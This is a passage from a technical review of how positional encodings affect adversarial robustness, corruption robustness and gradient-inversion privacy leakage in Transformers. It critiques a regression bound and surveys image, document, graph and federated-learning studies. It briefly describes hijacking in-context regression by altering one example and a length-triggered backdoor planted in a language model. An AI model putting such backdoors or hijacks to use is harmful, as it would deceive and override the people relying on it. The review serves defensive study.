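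The theorem is least informative for very short prompts. With six examples, Φ is already 11.5 without any attack, and the theorem covers only budgets below about 0.21.

The comparison also leaves out L_h. The clean theorem bounds the complexity of predictions and the adversarial theorem bounds that of losses, so a like-for-like comparison would multiply the clean term by 2(M + M_y) and the adversarial term by L_h. If M + M_y were 6 and L_x were 3, these factors would be 12 and 12.12 at ε = 0.02, which would add another 1% to the growth.

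A much larger L_x would make L_h the main effect of the attack. He and Xing do not report L_x, and they use the same L_h for both models. But a difference in vulnerability would most naturally appear in L_x, since it measures how strongly a model reacts to changes in its input. Adding P changes the vectors the model uses to compute attention scores, so it could raise or lower that sensitivity.

### Errors in the proof

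The surrogate loss is never smaller than the worst-case loss. He and Xing infer that the class of surrogate losses has at least as much Rademacher complexity as the class of worst-case losses, and call this monotonicity. The inference is invalid. Every function with values of +1 and −1 lies at or below the constant function 1, but the class of all such functions has a complexity of 1 and the class containing only the constant has a complexity of zero. The inference also fails for losses, which cannot be negative, because the class of all functions with values of 0 and 1 has a complexity of 1/2 and still lies at or below the constant 1.

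Rademacher complexity is monotonic in a different sense, since a subset of a class cannot have a higher complexity than the whole class. This property does not apply here because the worst-case losses are not a subset of the surrogate losses.

Earlier work had discussed the limits of surrogate losses. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), on which He and Xing build, reviews several bounds that use these losses. Its 2026 version concludes that such bounds do not limit the robust generalisation gap. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point.

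A surrogate loss can still give a valid limit on error under attack. It is never below the worst-case loss, so its average on new prompts is never below the average worst-case loss. An ordinary generalisation bound for the surrogate therefore limits test error under attack in terms of the surrogate's training error. This differs from a limit on the gap between training and test error under attack, because the surrogate's training error may be far above the model's training error under attack.

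A second problem is that He and Xing's theorems evaluate adversarial complexity on attacked prompts, after the surrogate has already added L_x ε to the error. Their definition uses the original prompts, which is correct because the worst-case loss already includes the attack. On the original prompts, their method would give a position term of L_h C_PE √d / √m, without the separate term C_PE ε / √m on which they base their claim of magnification. The attack would then affect the position term only through L_h, which also multiplies the bound without an encoding.

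The most harmful change to a prompt depends on the weights of the model under attack, so each model in the class has its own set of attacked prompts. Xiao and colleagues identify this dependence as the main difficulty in extending ordinary complexity bounds to attacks. Yet He and Xing's calculation holds the attacked queries fixed during the search for the weights that best match the random signs.

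The first term also relies on an adversarial version of the inverse-Lipschitz assumption, which already fails for this architecture on clean prompts.

### A valid method and a plausible result

Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem of the moving sample by comparing two models at the same altered prompt. Suppose the models have worst-case losses of 5 and 3 on the same original prompt. At the altered prompt that gives the first model its loss of 5, the second model's loss cannot exceed 3, since 3 is its maximum. The ordinary losses there differ by at least 2, the difference between the worst-case losses. Two models that make similar predictions on every permitted prompt must therefore have similar worst-case losses. A set of weights that covers the class of models then also covers the class of worst-case losses, and Dudley's integral turns the size of that cover into a bound.

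This comparison of two models also works for regression, although He and Xing use a surrogate because they consider the tools of Xiao and colleagues to be designed for classification. The comparison requires a continuous loss and a closed, bounded set of permitted changes, and He and Xing's attack meets both conditions. The later steps need a limit on the slope of the loss, which would hold if predictions and outputs were bounded. A bound of this kind would count the entries of P among the weights to cover, so it could include a term for a trainable encoding without the surrogate step.

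An increase of order ε/√m under attack is plausible, although He and Xing's proof does not establish it. Yin and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, complexity under attack is never lower than it is without an attack. Xiao and colleagues use a related lower bound of εW / (2√n), where n is the number of training examples, and W and ε are the maximum lengths of the weight vector and the attacker's change. This bound would rise if an encoding allowed a linear classifier to have a longer weight vector. He and Xing's model is harder to analyse because the attacker can also change the examples from which the model derives its weights.

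Bounds of this type may still explain little about vulnerability in practice. *Bridging the Gap* gives a bound for ordinary deep networks under attack that has the same form as the best clean bound, but uses the size of the attacked inputs instead of the original ones. A small attack therefore barely changes the bound, so the large robust generalisation gaps in trained networks need another explanation. Xiao and colleagues point to the weights, which in their experiments were larger relative to the prediction margins after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

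He and Xing also suggest, based on the term C_PE ε / √m, that perturbing positional information may become a greater threat than disturbing the content under stronger attacks. This does not follow, because the attacker in their theorem never changes P or the order of the examples. The term comes from altered numbers in the query, multiplied by weights that the encoding has shifted. Even within the formula, it exceeds the clean position term only when ε is greater than √d, or about 2.24, which is more than seven times the strongest attack described in their experiment.

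### The attack experiment

He and Xing used PGD to attack the models from their clean experiment. They ran 40 steps of size ε/10 to maximise the squared error on the query. Those steps are enough to cross the permitted region twice. They again averaged the results over six random seeds.

At ε = 0.02, the model with a trainable encoding had the larger gap, as it did on clean prompts. In separate curves for stronger attacks, including ε = 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3, the gap rises with ε and falls as prompts get longer. He and Xing present these results only as curves and tabulate gaps only for clean prompts.

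The comparison at ε = 0.02 cannot show whether the attack increases the encoding's harm to generalisation. With 30 examples, the two models' clean gaps differ by 0.128. A 0.9% increase would change this difference by only about 0.001, far less than the noise in the clean measurements, so the attacked comparison mostly repeats the clean one. A useful test would plot the difference between the two models at several attack strengths, but the curves for stronger attacks vary only attack strength and prompt length.

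The gap's rise with ε is also hard to interpret, because He and Xing do not say whether they attacked the training prompts as well as the new ones when calculating it. If they attacked only the new prompts, a successful attack would widen the gap for any model, since it would increase test error and leave training error unchanged.

He and Xing take the decline at longer lengths as evidence that more examples improve robustness. But the clean gap also falls as prompts become longer, and the attack becomes relatively weaker because its fixed total budget is a smaller fraction of a longer prompt.

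### One altered example

A different attack on the same kind of regression task shows that a model without positional encoding can still be highly vulnerable. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied hijacking, in which the attacker tries to force a particular wrong answer. The attacker may change one or more examples by any amount.

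Their theorem concerns a linear Transformer, which has one attention layer and no softmax. After training on regression tasks, its prediction from M examples has the form

(1/M) × (sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples)ᵀ W x_q

where W is a trained matrix and x_q is the query. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, W is 1 and the correct rule is y = 2x. The examples (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, 2) each contribute 2 to the sum, so for a query of 1 the model correctly predicts 6/3 = 2. An attacker who wants it to predict 100 must raise the sum to 300. Replacing the first example with (1, 296) does this, and so does replacing it with (148, 2).

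Anwar and colleagues prove that such a replacement exists for any target answer, except on inputs that have probability zero. It exists at every stage of training, whichever example the attacker replaces. Their proof that any example will do relies on the model having no positional encoding and therefore treating every place in the list alike. They attribute the weakness to the learned method of regression, which resembles one step of gradient descent and cannot detect and discard an outlier. Ordinary least squares, which is not a neural network, has a similar weakness.

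They also attacked GPT-2-style Transformers with a causal mask and learned position vectors. These models received 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. Changing the input of one example was usually enough to bring an eight-layer model's answer close to the attacker's target. An attacker who changed only outputs generally had to change those of several examples, whereas one is enough for the linear Transformer.

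This difference is not evidence that position vectors protect a model, because the GPT-2-style models also have a softmax, more layers and a different input format, and Anwar and colleagues did not test them without the position vectors. The linear result shows that vulnerability in this task can come from the regression method alone, so a comparison of encodings has to measure how much vulnerability the encodings add. This result does not contradict He and Xing, whose attacker has a small total budget and cannot change outputs.

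Anwar and colleagues also tested whether longer prompts improve robustness, using models trained and tested at the same length. Robustness improved with length when the attacker could change a fixed number of examples, but stayed about the same when the attacker could change a fixed proportion of them. The fixed total budget in He and Xing's result resembles the first case, so the result may not hold for an attacker whose budget grows with the prompt.

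Adversarial training had a large effect on the GPT-2-style models without any change to their architecture or type of encoding. Training against attacks on three examples could make a model much more robust to attacks on seven. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly fell when the training attacks changed inputs, and fell moderately when they changed outputs.

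Even models with the same design and training procedure can have different weaknesses. Among the larger models, an attack designed for one often failed to produce the attacker's intended answer in another that differed only in its random seed. A bound for a whole class of models cannot predict these differences or the benefit of adversarial training.

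## Image models with and without positional encodings under corruption and attack

Image classification allows a more direct comparison than regression, because researchers can train the same network with and without a positional encoding and then corrupt or attack its inputs. In the main experiments that did this, the networks without an encoding were less robust.

### Removing the encoding from a small image model

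Mao, Qi and colleagues made an early comparison in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021; CVPR 2022). They trained DeiT-Ti, an image classifier with 5.7 million parameters, with no positional encoding and with each of four types: learned absolute vectors, sinusoidal vectors, Shaw and colleagues' relative vectors, and an input-conditioned encoding, which computes its position vectors from the image.

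They attacked each model with FGSM and five-step PGD. Both attacks could change each colour value by at most 1, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings that lack the colours and textures of photographs.

| Encoding | Clean images | FGSM | Share of clean accuracy kept under FGSM | PGD | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 15.8% | 23% | 3.6% | 12.0% |
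| Learned absolute | 72.2% | 22.3% | 31% | 6.2% | 20.3% |
| Sinusoidal | 72.0% | 21.9% | 30% | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| Relative | 71.8% | 22.3% | 31% | 6.1% | 18.6% |
| Input-conditioned | 72.4% | 21.5% | 30% | 5.3% | 18.0% |

The model without a positional encoding was 3.9 points less accurate than the one with learned absolute vectors on clean images, and 6.5 points less accurate under FGSM. The four encodings differed from each other by at most 0.8 points under FGSM. The model without an encoding also did worst on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption such as noise and blur. Its error score was 82.4, while the others scored between 71.1 and 72.5.

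The results on sketches suggest a reason. Mao and colleagues conclude that a model needs position information to learn to recognise objects by shape. Without it, an unmasked model receives unordered patches and has to rely more on what each patch contains, such as fur or fabric. Noise and attacks change that content but not the arrangement of the patches.

FGSM is a weak attack and can rank models wrongly. In another experiment by Mao and colleagues, a different method of turning the image into tokens raised accuracy under FGSM from 22.3% to 25.4% but lowered it under PGD from 6.2% to 4.7%. The model without a positional encoding does worst under both attacks, but PGD was run for only five steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), which compares models by their training method, uses PGD with 20 and 40 steps.

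Stronger attacks can reduce the accuracy of any ordinary model to almost nothing, so a comparison of encodings would show little. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), PGD reduced the accuracy of DeiT-S, a larger relative of DeiT-Ti, to about 1% on a variant of ImageNet-100. Adversarially trained models would provide a more informative test, because they keep enough accuracy under strong attacks for differences to appear.

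The lower robust accuracy may also have a cause unrelated to position, since a model that is worse at classifying clean images is usually worse at classifying attacked ones too. Mao and colleagues tested other changes to DeiT-Ti that lowered its clean accuracy by about as much as removing the encoding did.

| Version of DeiT-Ti | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with learned absolute vectors | 72.2% | 22.3% | 6.2% |
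| No encoding | 68.3% | 15.8% | 3.6% |
| One attention head | 69.0% | 17.6% | 4.3% |
| Attention limited to nearby patches | 69.1% | 21.0% | 9.0% |

The model with one attention head kept its position vectors but still lost most of the robustness that the model without an encoding lost. The model with local attention lost little under FGSM and did better than the standard version under PGD. Under FGSM, the model without an encoding was about 2 points worse than the one-head model and 5 points worse than the local-attention model, compared with 6.5 points worse than the standard version. Removing the encoding therefore seems to reduce robustness by more than the lower clean accuracy would suggest, but the additional effect could be small. Mao and colleagues give a single figure for each model, so the random variation between training runs is unknown.

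### Position-aware attention scaling

Since none of the four encodings stood out, Mao and colleagues designed one that they hoped would improve robustness. Their position-aware attention scaling multiplies each attention score by a learned number that depends on the positions of the query and the key:

softmax(QKᵀ ⊙ W / √d) V

Here W is a matrix with one entry for every pair of positions, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. For 196 patches, W has 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries.

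The learned factors are meant to limit how much attention an attack can redirect. If an attack raises the score of a background patch from 0 to 4, the patch's weight before normalisation rises from 1 to 54.6. With a factor of 0.25 for that pair of positions, the score reaches only 1 and the weight only 2.7. But the factor is the same for every image, so it also weakens the connection in images where the patch shows part of the object. A small factor also moves negative scores closer to zero. A score of −4 becomes −1, which gives an irrelevant patch more weight.

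Mao and colleagues measured a small benefit when they tested the method in RVT-Ti, a network that combines the design choices they had found most robust. With scaling in the first 11 layers, accuracy under FGSM was 35.3%, compared with 34.8% for learned absolute vectors in the same layers. The version of RVT-Ti they recommend reaches 42.7%, but most of this further gain comes from a training method that randomly crops, flips or adds noise to individual patches.

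Other parts of the network also mattered more than the type of encoding. DeiT-Ti normally classifies an image from the output of one special token. When Mao and colleagues averaged the outputs of all the patches instead, accuracy under FGSM rose from 22.3% to 28.4%.

### Compression, blur and a stable map of the image

Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, studied corruption without an attacker. He trained models of about 22 million parameters on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, using four random seeds for each type of model. He then tested them on blurred images and on images with heavy JPEG compression, which replaces fine texture with blocky patterns but preserves the rough layout. His fragility score is the share of clean accuracy that a model loses:

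fragility = 1 − (accuracy on corrupted images / accuracy on clean images)

One group of models used learned position vectors but received the patches in a new random order at every training step, so no vector corresponded to a fixed place in the image. The third column below is calculated from the averages in the first two.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Fragility under JPEG | Approximate accuracy under JPEG | Fragility under blur |
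|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 69.0% | 0.30 | 48% | 0.15 |
| Sinusoidal | 65.7% | 0.44 | 37% | 0.21 |
| Learned absolute | 64.1% | 0.43 | 36% | 0.18 |
| No encoding | 56.8% | 0.65 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Learned absolute, shuffled patches | 56.0% | 0.63 | 21% | 0.24 |

Under compression, the models trained on shuffled patches did about as badly as those without an encoding. Position vectors are therefore not enough by themselves, but they help when each one corresponds to the same place throughout training. The milder changes of position in *ComRoPE* and AdPE mostly preserve this correspondence.

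To examine what happens inside the models, Mannes introduced the spatial similarity distance correlation. This is the rank correlation, across all pairs of patches, between how similar the network's internal vectors for the two patches are and how close the patches are in the image. Suppose patches A, B and C lie in a row. If the similarity is 0.8 for A and B, 0.7 for B and C, and 0.3 for A and C, the closer pairs are also the more similar ones, so the correlation is high.

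Neighbouring patches often look alike, so the correlation can be high even in a network that has no position information. In untrained networks without an encoding, it was about 0.57 to 0.64. Mannes therefore shuffled the patches at test time while leaving the position signal in its original order. Patches with neighbouring indices then no longer show neighbouring parts of the image, so any remaining correlation must come from position. The correlation fell to almost zero in the models without an encoding and in those trained on shuffled patches, but remained substantial with each of the three ordinary encodings.

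Mannes then weakened the learned position vectors of trained models by multiplying them by a factor α. The middle column shows how much the correlation across the first layer increases when the patches are shuffled.

| α | Increase in correlation | Fragility under JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 |

Most of the rise in fragility happened while the correlation was disappearing. At α = 0.1, the models were as fragile as models that never had an encoding. The pattern was similar but more gradual with sinusoidal vectors, in a test with one seed.

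These results support the view that a stable map of positions helps a model cope with damaged texture, but they do not isolate that cause. Mannes acknowledges that scaling weakens the position signal as well as the spatial structure. The network was also never trained with weakened vectors, so they could harm it for other reasons. As in Mao and colleagues' study, the models with the lowest clean accuracy were also the most fragile. Mannes notes that the models differ much more in fragility than in clean accuracy, but this does not rule out that the more fragile models are worse overall.

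The study is narrow in scope, as Mannes states. It covers one model size, trained from scratch, and two types of corruption. It includes no adversarial attacks, so RoPE's low fragility under compression is not evidence that it resists attacks.

### Use of position in larger pretrained models

In October 2026, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues extended this work to existing pretrained models in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In four models with learned absolute encodings, they found that about 20 of the 3,840 features each responded to particular rows or columns of the image.

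They then edited these position features without changing any pixels. Swapping a patch's features with those of the patch at the same position in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, because the features still indicated the correct position. Moving them between different patches of the same image lowered it by a further 24 to 31 points in the three models that could classify images, which shows that these models depend on information about each patch's position.

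This is compatible with Naseer and colleagues' finding that a DeiT model without an encoding still classifies images reasonably well. A model comes to depend on an encoding when trained with one, but can learn to manage without position information if it never receives any.

The study may also help explain why RoPE is less fragile under compression. Mannes had suggested that RoPE does better because it supplies position information in every layer, whereas absolute vectors enter only once. Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six of a model's 12 layers and found that the later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. When they removed the position features from models with absolute vectors, later layers did not restore the structure. But they did not test corrupted images, so the link between this rebuilding and robustness remains a hypothesis.

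### Rotated images

Rotation changes both the contents of the patches and their arrangement. This matters in medical imaging, where patients rarely lie at exactly the same angle. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi, 2026) studied simPE, an encoding designed for medical images. simPE calculates how similar each token is to every other token, then turns the resulting table of similarities into one vector per token, without using coordinates.

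Santomauro and colleagues prove that a small rotation can change this encoding only slightly. Let X be the matrix of N token vectors and RX the same vectors after a rotation R. The bound is

size of change in simPE ≤ 2 L₁ L₂ √N × size of (RX − X)

where L₁ limits how fast the similarities can change with the tokens, and L₂ limits how fast the encoding can change with the similarities. For small angles, the right-hand side grows in proportion to the angle. With 196 tokens, 2√N is 28, so the guarantee is tight only if L₁ and L₂ are small. Santomauro and colleagues do not estimate either.

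The bound also concerns a rotation R of each token's feature vector, which differs from rotating an image. Rotating an image moves objects across patch boundaries and changes the pixels in each patch. If the similarity is an ordinary dot product, rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged, whereas rotating the image would generally change it.

The bound also cannot explain an advantage over learned absolute vectors. Those vectors do not depend on the image, so they stay the same when it rotates and are perfectly stable by this standard. Rotation still causes difficulty because it moves the content, so familiar shapes appear with unfamiliar position vectors.

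Santomauro and colleagues also compared the two encodings by training small four-layer models on upright images and testing them on rotated ones. The table gives accuracy for simPE first and learned vectors second.

| Images | Smallest angle tested | Intermediate angle | Largest angle tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows (four directions) | 5°: 99.5%, 98.0% | 15°: 89.5%, 65.5% | 25°: 82.5%, 33.5% |
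| Digits | 15°: 86.2%, 66.3% | 45°: 31.5%, 12.0% | 90°: 18.7%, 3.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 5°: 84.7%, 76.7% | 15°: 64.6%, 58.2% | 30°: 23.8%, 32.8% |
| Shapes | 15°: 97.3%, 76.8% | 45°: 63.5%, 69.8% | 90°: 39.5%, 40.5% |

The arrows are the clearest evidence for simPE, because the two models started almost level and the gap between them widened as the angle grew. On FashionMNIST, simPE already led by 8 points at 5 degrees and its lead did not grow, so it may just have been better at classifying clothing. Results on upright test images would show whether it was, but the comparison doesn't include them. Learned vectors overtook simPE at 30 degrees on FashionMNIST and at 45 degrees on the shapes.

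The experiment also doesn't test a model with no positional encoding. Such a model ignores where the patches are, so it too could be less sensitive to rotation than one with learned vectors. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether simPE's similarities help or whether the learned vectors simply hurt performance on rotated images.

Removing the positional encoding did not protect an image model against rotation in one segmentation test. *What DINO saw* (2026) measured how closely the regions that models labelled in an image overlapped with the correct ones, with a maximum score of 1. Rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.456 for DINOv2, a widely used image model, and from 0.757 to 0.436 for a version without a positional encoding. On a square grid, this rotation moves each patch to another place and rotates its contents. The model without an encoding cannot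 detect the move, so its whole loss must come from the rotated contents.

The usual form of rotary encoding (RoPE) for images, which turns some pairs of numbers according to the row and others according to the column, also offers little protection. In *nD-RoPE*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on ImageNet photographs rotated by 30 degrees. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.1% with learned absolute vectors and from 81.0% to 70.6% with standard RoPE. With their version, which measures position along three directions 120 degrees apart, it fell only from 80.8% to 78.5%. They attribute this to its more even treatment of directions, but that does not explain why its lead over standard RoPE was about 8 points at 30 degrees, under 3 at 60 and 10 at 120.

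### How the image results fit with the regression theorem

He and Xing concluded from their bound that Transformers with a positional encoding are more vulnerable to attack. This conclusion conflicts with Mao and colleagues' results if it is read as a general claim about robust accuracy. The bound itself is compatible with those results because it concerns a different task and a different quantity.

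Unlike the order of examples in the regression task, the arrangement of patches in a photograph helps to identify the object, as the experiment with misplaced position features showed. Mannes's shuffled training is the closest image counterpart to the regression task, because its models have trainable position vectors that carry no information about patch location. Those models reached 56.0% accuracy on clean images, slightly below the 56.8% of the models without an encoding. The ordinary models therefore benefited from the information in the encoding, not from the additional parameters.

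How much position helps also varies from one image to another. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) separates images whose classification depends on position from those whose classification does not, and finds that models use position to some extent even in the second group, to link neighbouring patches. It also gives rotary models a learned factor that multiplies the rotation angles, so training can shrink them where position is of little use.

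The theorem also limits the generalisation gap, while the image studies measure only accuracy on new data. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, learned vectors lowered test error by 3.9 percentage points on clean images and by 6.5 points under FGSM. If the vectors lowered the corresponding training error by more, they widened the generalisation gap even though they made the model more accurate on test images. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Mannes reports training accuracy, so their results cannot show whether the gap grew or shrank.

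Any penalty of the kind He and Xing describe may also be too small to notice in image models. The term that an encoding adds to their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. They trained on 309 prompts, while ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the term would be about 64 times smaller if everything else in the formula stayed the same. This is only a rough indication, because the constants for an image classifier could be quite different.

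In these image models, training the position vectors instead of fixing them had no visible effect on robustness, while removing position information altogether made it worse. In DeiT-Ti, a learned table for 196 patches has about 38,000 parameters, less than 1% of the model, and a sinusoidal encoding has none. The two gave nearly the same accuracy under FGSM and PGD, and in Mannes's models they were nearly equally fragile under compression.

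## What an attacker can reach through position information

The claim that a positional encoding makes a model more vulnerable can mean that ordinary attacks, which alter the content of an input, do more damage to a model with an encoding. It can also mean that the encoding enlarges the attack surface, the set of things an attacker can change or observe. He and Xing's bound concerns the first meaning, but their warning about attacks on positional information concerns the second.

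Either claim could be true without the other. An encoding might help an image model withstand altered pixels and still expose private training images. How serious that exposure is depends on what access the attacker has.

### The order and length of a prompt

Anyone who writes a prompt controls its order and length. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) searched for harmful orders of the answer options in multiple-choice questions. Llama2-7B scored above chance wherever the correct answer was placed, but below chance on the harmful orders. The paper concludes that a preference for certain positions cannot explain this, and that the arrangement of the wrong answers also matters.

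Below-chance accuracy is less striking than it sounds, because four options have 24 possible orders and an attacker needs only one that fails. A model that guessed afresh each time would be right 25% of the time, but almost never in all 24 orders.

The person who arranges a prompt usually wants a correct answer, so the risk comes from outsiders who supply part of the input, such as someone whose web page a search tool retrieves. They can make the page longer, which pushes the passages before and after it further apart, but they usually cannot choose where it appears among the other results.

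### Position indices and embeddings

*PE-Attack* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies a more direct attack, which gives a model false information about its tokens' positions. This is an evasion attack, which misleads a model after training. The paper also develops ways of altering inputs that apply to the Transformer and its variants. It concludes from experiments on text, images and time series that the weakness could be universal and could transfer between models.

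"Universal" refers to the range of tasks and models, not to how many people could carry out the attack. Someone using a hosted chatbot cannot set the indices, because the provider's software assigns them. People who run an open-weight model can often set them, but they already control the model. The same limits apply to Wang and Chen's "skip position attack", which multiplies the indices and which they tested on their own models.

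An outsider can seldom set the position indices of an ordinary text model directly. An intruder in the provider's software could change them, but could usually change the text or the answer too. False positions would mainly help the intruder avoid notice, since nothing unusual would appear in a log of the conversation.

Some models, however, receive positions from outside. Software that extracts information from scanned documents often first runs optical character recognition (OCR), which returns each piece of text with a box marking its position on the page. The model turns the box coordinates into position embeddings. Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, shifted the boxes and left the text and image unchanged. Each shifted box had to overlap the original by at least 60% of the total area the two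 covered, so a box could move sideways by up to a quarter of its width.

The table shows by how many points these changes lowered the F1 score of the model LayoutLMv3. F1 combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

| Change | Forms (FUNSD) | Receipts (CORD) | Receipts (SROIE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes shifted at random | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Boxes shifted by PGD | 13.3 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
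| A tenth of the characters replaced | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 |

With boxes around whole lines, position mattered more than spelling on the forms and less on the receipts. When PGD shifted the boxes of single words on the forms, the score fell by only about 1.3 points.

An attacker would need access to the OCR output to move only the boxes. Someone who designs or edits the document could move the printed text, which moves the boxes too. When Nguyen and Le moved the pixels along with the boxes, the score on the forms fell by 13.2 points with PGD and by 16.2 points with random shifts. Random shifts did more damage, so PGD had not found the worst case. Models that read text directly from pixels receive no boxes, so this attack does not apply to them.

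Graph Transformers also take positions from their data. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked five such models in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, most of which compute encodings from the links between nodes. Suppose five nodes form a chain, A–B–C–D–E. Adding a link between A and E shortens three of the ten distances between nodes: A to E (from 4 to 1), and A to D and B to E (both from 3 to 2). In a social network, an attacker could add links by creating accounts.

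In some of Foth and colleagues' tests, adding nodes to a graph and changing 2% of its links halved a model's accuracy. The links also affect other parts of these models, so the encoding does not cause the whole loss. Training on attacked graphs made the models substantially more robust.

### Training data and shared gradients

An attacker with access to training can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, in a language model. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) shows that the trigger can be the length of the input.

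Position embeddings can also reveal private data. In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. Each participant sends a central server its gradients, which describe how the model's weights should change to reduce error on its local examples. In a gradient inversion attack, the server tries to reconstruct those examples from the gradients.

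Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explained in *APRIL* why learned position embeddings make it easier to recover images from an image model's gradients. The model adds each position vector to the vector of a patch, so the same small change to either one has the same effect on the loss. The gradient of the position vector therefore also shows how the loss depends on the patch, which participants would not otherwise reveal. In a simplified network, an exact method used this information to recover a single image almost perfectly. That method does not work on several images at once or on the standard design, which has a normalisation step before attention. A slower method of trial and correction still recovered recognisable images in those cases.

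Lu and colleagues proposed using a fixed encoding or keeping the position gradient on the participant's computer. Without that gradient, the slower method produced meaningless images whose gradients nearly matched the real ones. To check whether withholding any gradient would have this effect, they also tried withholding others. In a small model, withholding the 6,528 numbers of the position gradient defeated the attack, but withholding about 590,000 numbers from any one of the four main layers did not.

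Ren, Liu and colleagues, in *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle*, a paper at the 2023 CVPR conference, tried to protect images without giving up learned embeddings. Their method changes training in three ways:

1. It shuffles a small share of each image's patches among themselves.
2. It gives all the shuffled patches the same "unknown" position vector.
3. It trains the remaining position vectors to indicate their row and column more clearly.

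Lu and colleagues' attack was used to reconstruct 1,000 ImageNet images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely a copy matches the original, and each 10-decibel increase means the squared error is a tenth as large. A closer copy also has higher structural similarity, lower squared error and lower perceptual difference.

| Version of DeiT-S | Accuracy | Squared error | PSNR | Structural similarity | Perceptual difference |
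|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embeddings | 79.8% | 0.035 | 18.9 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| No encoding | 77.5% | 0.038 | 20.2 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Masked Jigsaw Puzzle | 80.5% | 0.106 | 11.5 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The method made the copies much worse and slightly raised accuracy. Shuffling alone lowered accuracy to 79.2%, the shared vector raised it to 80.1%, and the third change brought it to 80.5%. The method also reduced the error score on corrupted images from 54.6 to 40.8 and raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 19.2% to 21.6%. Ren and colleagues describe ImageNet-A as adversarial, but it consists of naturally difficult photographs, so this result does not show resistance to an attacker who alters pixels.

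The model without an encoding does not fit the paper's claim that position embeddings cause the leakage. Its copies were closer to the originals by three of the five measures, including PSNR, but further away by squared error and a measure based on image frequencies. Ren and colleagues note that this model seems at higher risk. Withholding a position gradient may therefore affect privacy quite differently from training without an encoding.

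Later work shows that the protection depends on the attack. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models*, tested the method against an attack that gradually adjusts an image until its gradients match the leaked ones. On unshuffled images, the method gave practically no protection, with a PSNR of 14.25 without it and 14.20 with it. They had to rebuild the attack from published descriptions and acknowledge that their version was not optimal.

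The results for text were much stronger. An attack on a small model recovered 41.8% of the tokens in restaurant and business reviews. Shuffling the training text did not change this figure, but hiding the positions by replacing 90% of the position vectors with the shared one reduced it to 1.2%, or 3.2% when the attack ran six times as long.

Ye and colleagues measured the method's main accuracy gains with 50% of the tokens selected for shuffling, not 90%. BERT's accuracy on one set of reviews rose from 70.1% to 70.7%. With 10% selected, a much longer attack recovered most of a sample review in readable form. The results therefore do not show that a single setting gives both the strongest protection and the better accuracy.

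A fixed encoding may also protect text less well than images. *Decepticons* (2022) finds that when a server sends participants a deliberately altered model, either a learned or a fixed encoding can help the server put recovered words back in order.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, gives the clearest evidence that trainable position embeddings can increase leakage. It examines LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while most of the model's weights stay frozen. With frozen position embeddings, reconstructed images often had their patches in the wrong places. Badiya and colleagues then added trainable position embeddings to the later layers and repeated three attacks on small photographs.

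| Attack | PSNR with frozen embeddings | PSNR with added trainable embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| APRIL | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| GradViT | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| GIAS | 15.8 | 25.9 |

The squared error of GIAS, an attack that uses an image generator to keep its reconstructions realistic, fell to about a tenth of its previous value, while the other two attacks changed little. The large gain also required participants to send the gradient of a single image or a small batch. When they sent the combined result of several training steps, GIAS improved by only 2 to 3 decibels. Strong random noise in the gradients blocked the reconstruction but also made the trained model less accurate.

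Badiya and colleagues call their server "honest but curious" because it follows the agreed training procedure, but it chooses the architecture, including the extra embeddings that make the attack work. Participants could reduce this risk by checking which parameters they are asked to train.

### The effect of removing the encoding

Removing the encoding would close some of these channels but leave others open.

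| What the attacker can use | Who usually has access | After removing the encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the input | Anyone who arranges the prompt | No effect without a mask; still matters in causal models with several layers |
| Length of the input | Anyone who adds text | The model can still detect it |
| Position indices | Whoever runs the model | No effect |
| Boxes in a document | Whoever edits the page or the OCR output | No effect through the encoding, but the model loses the layout |
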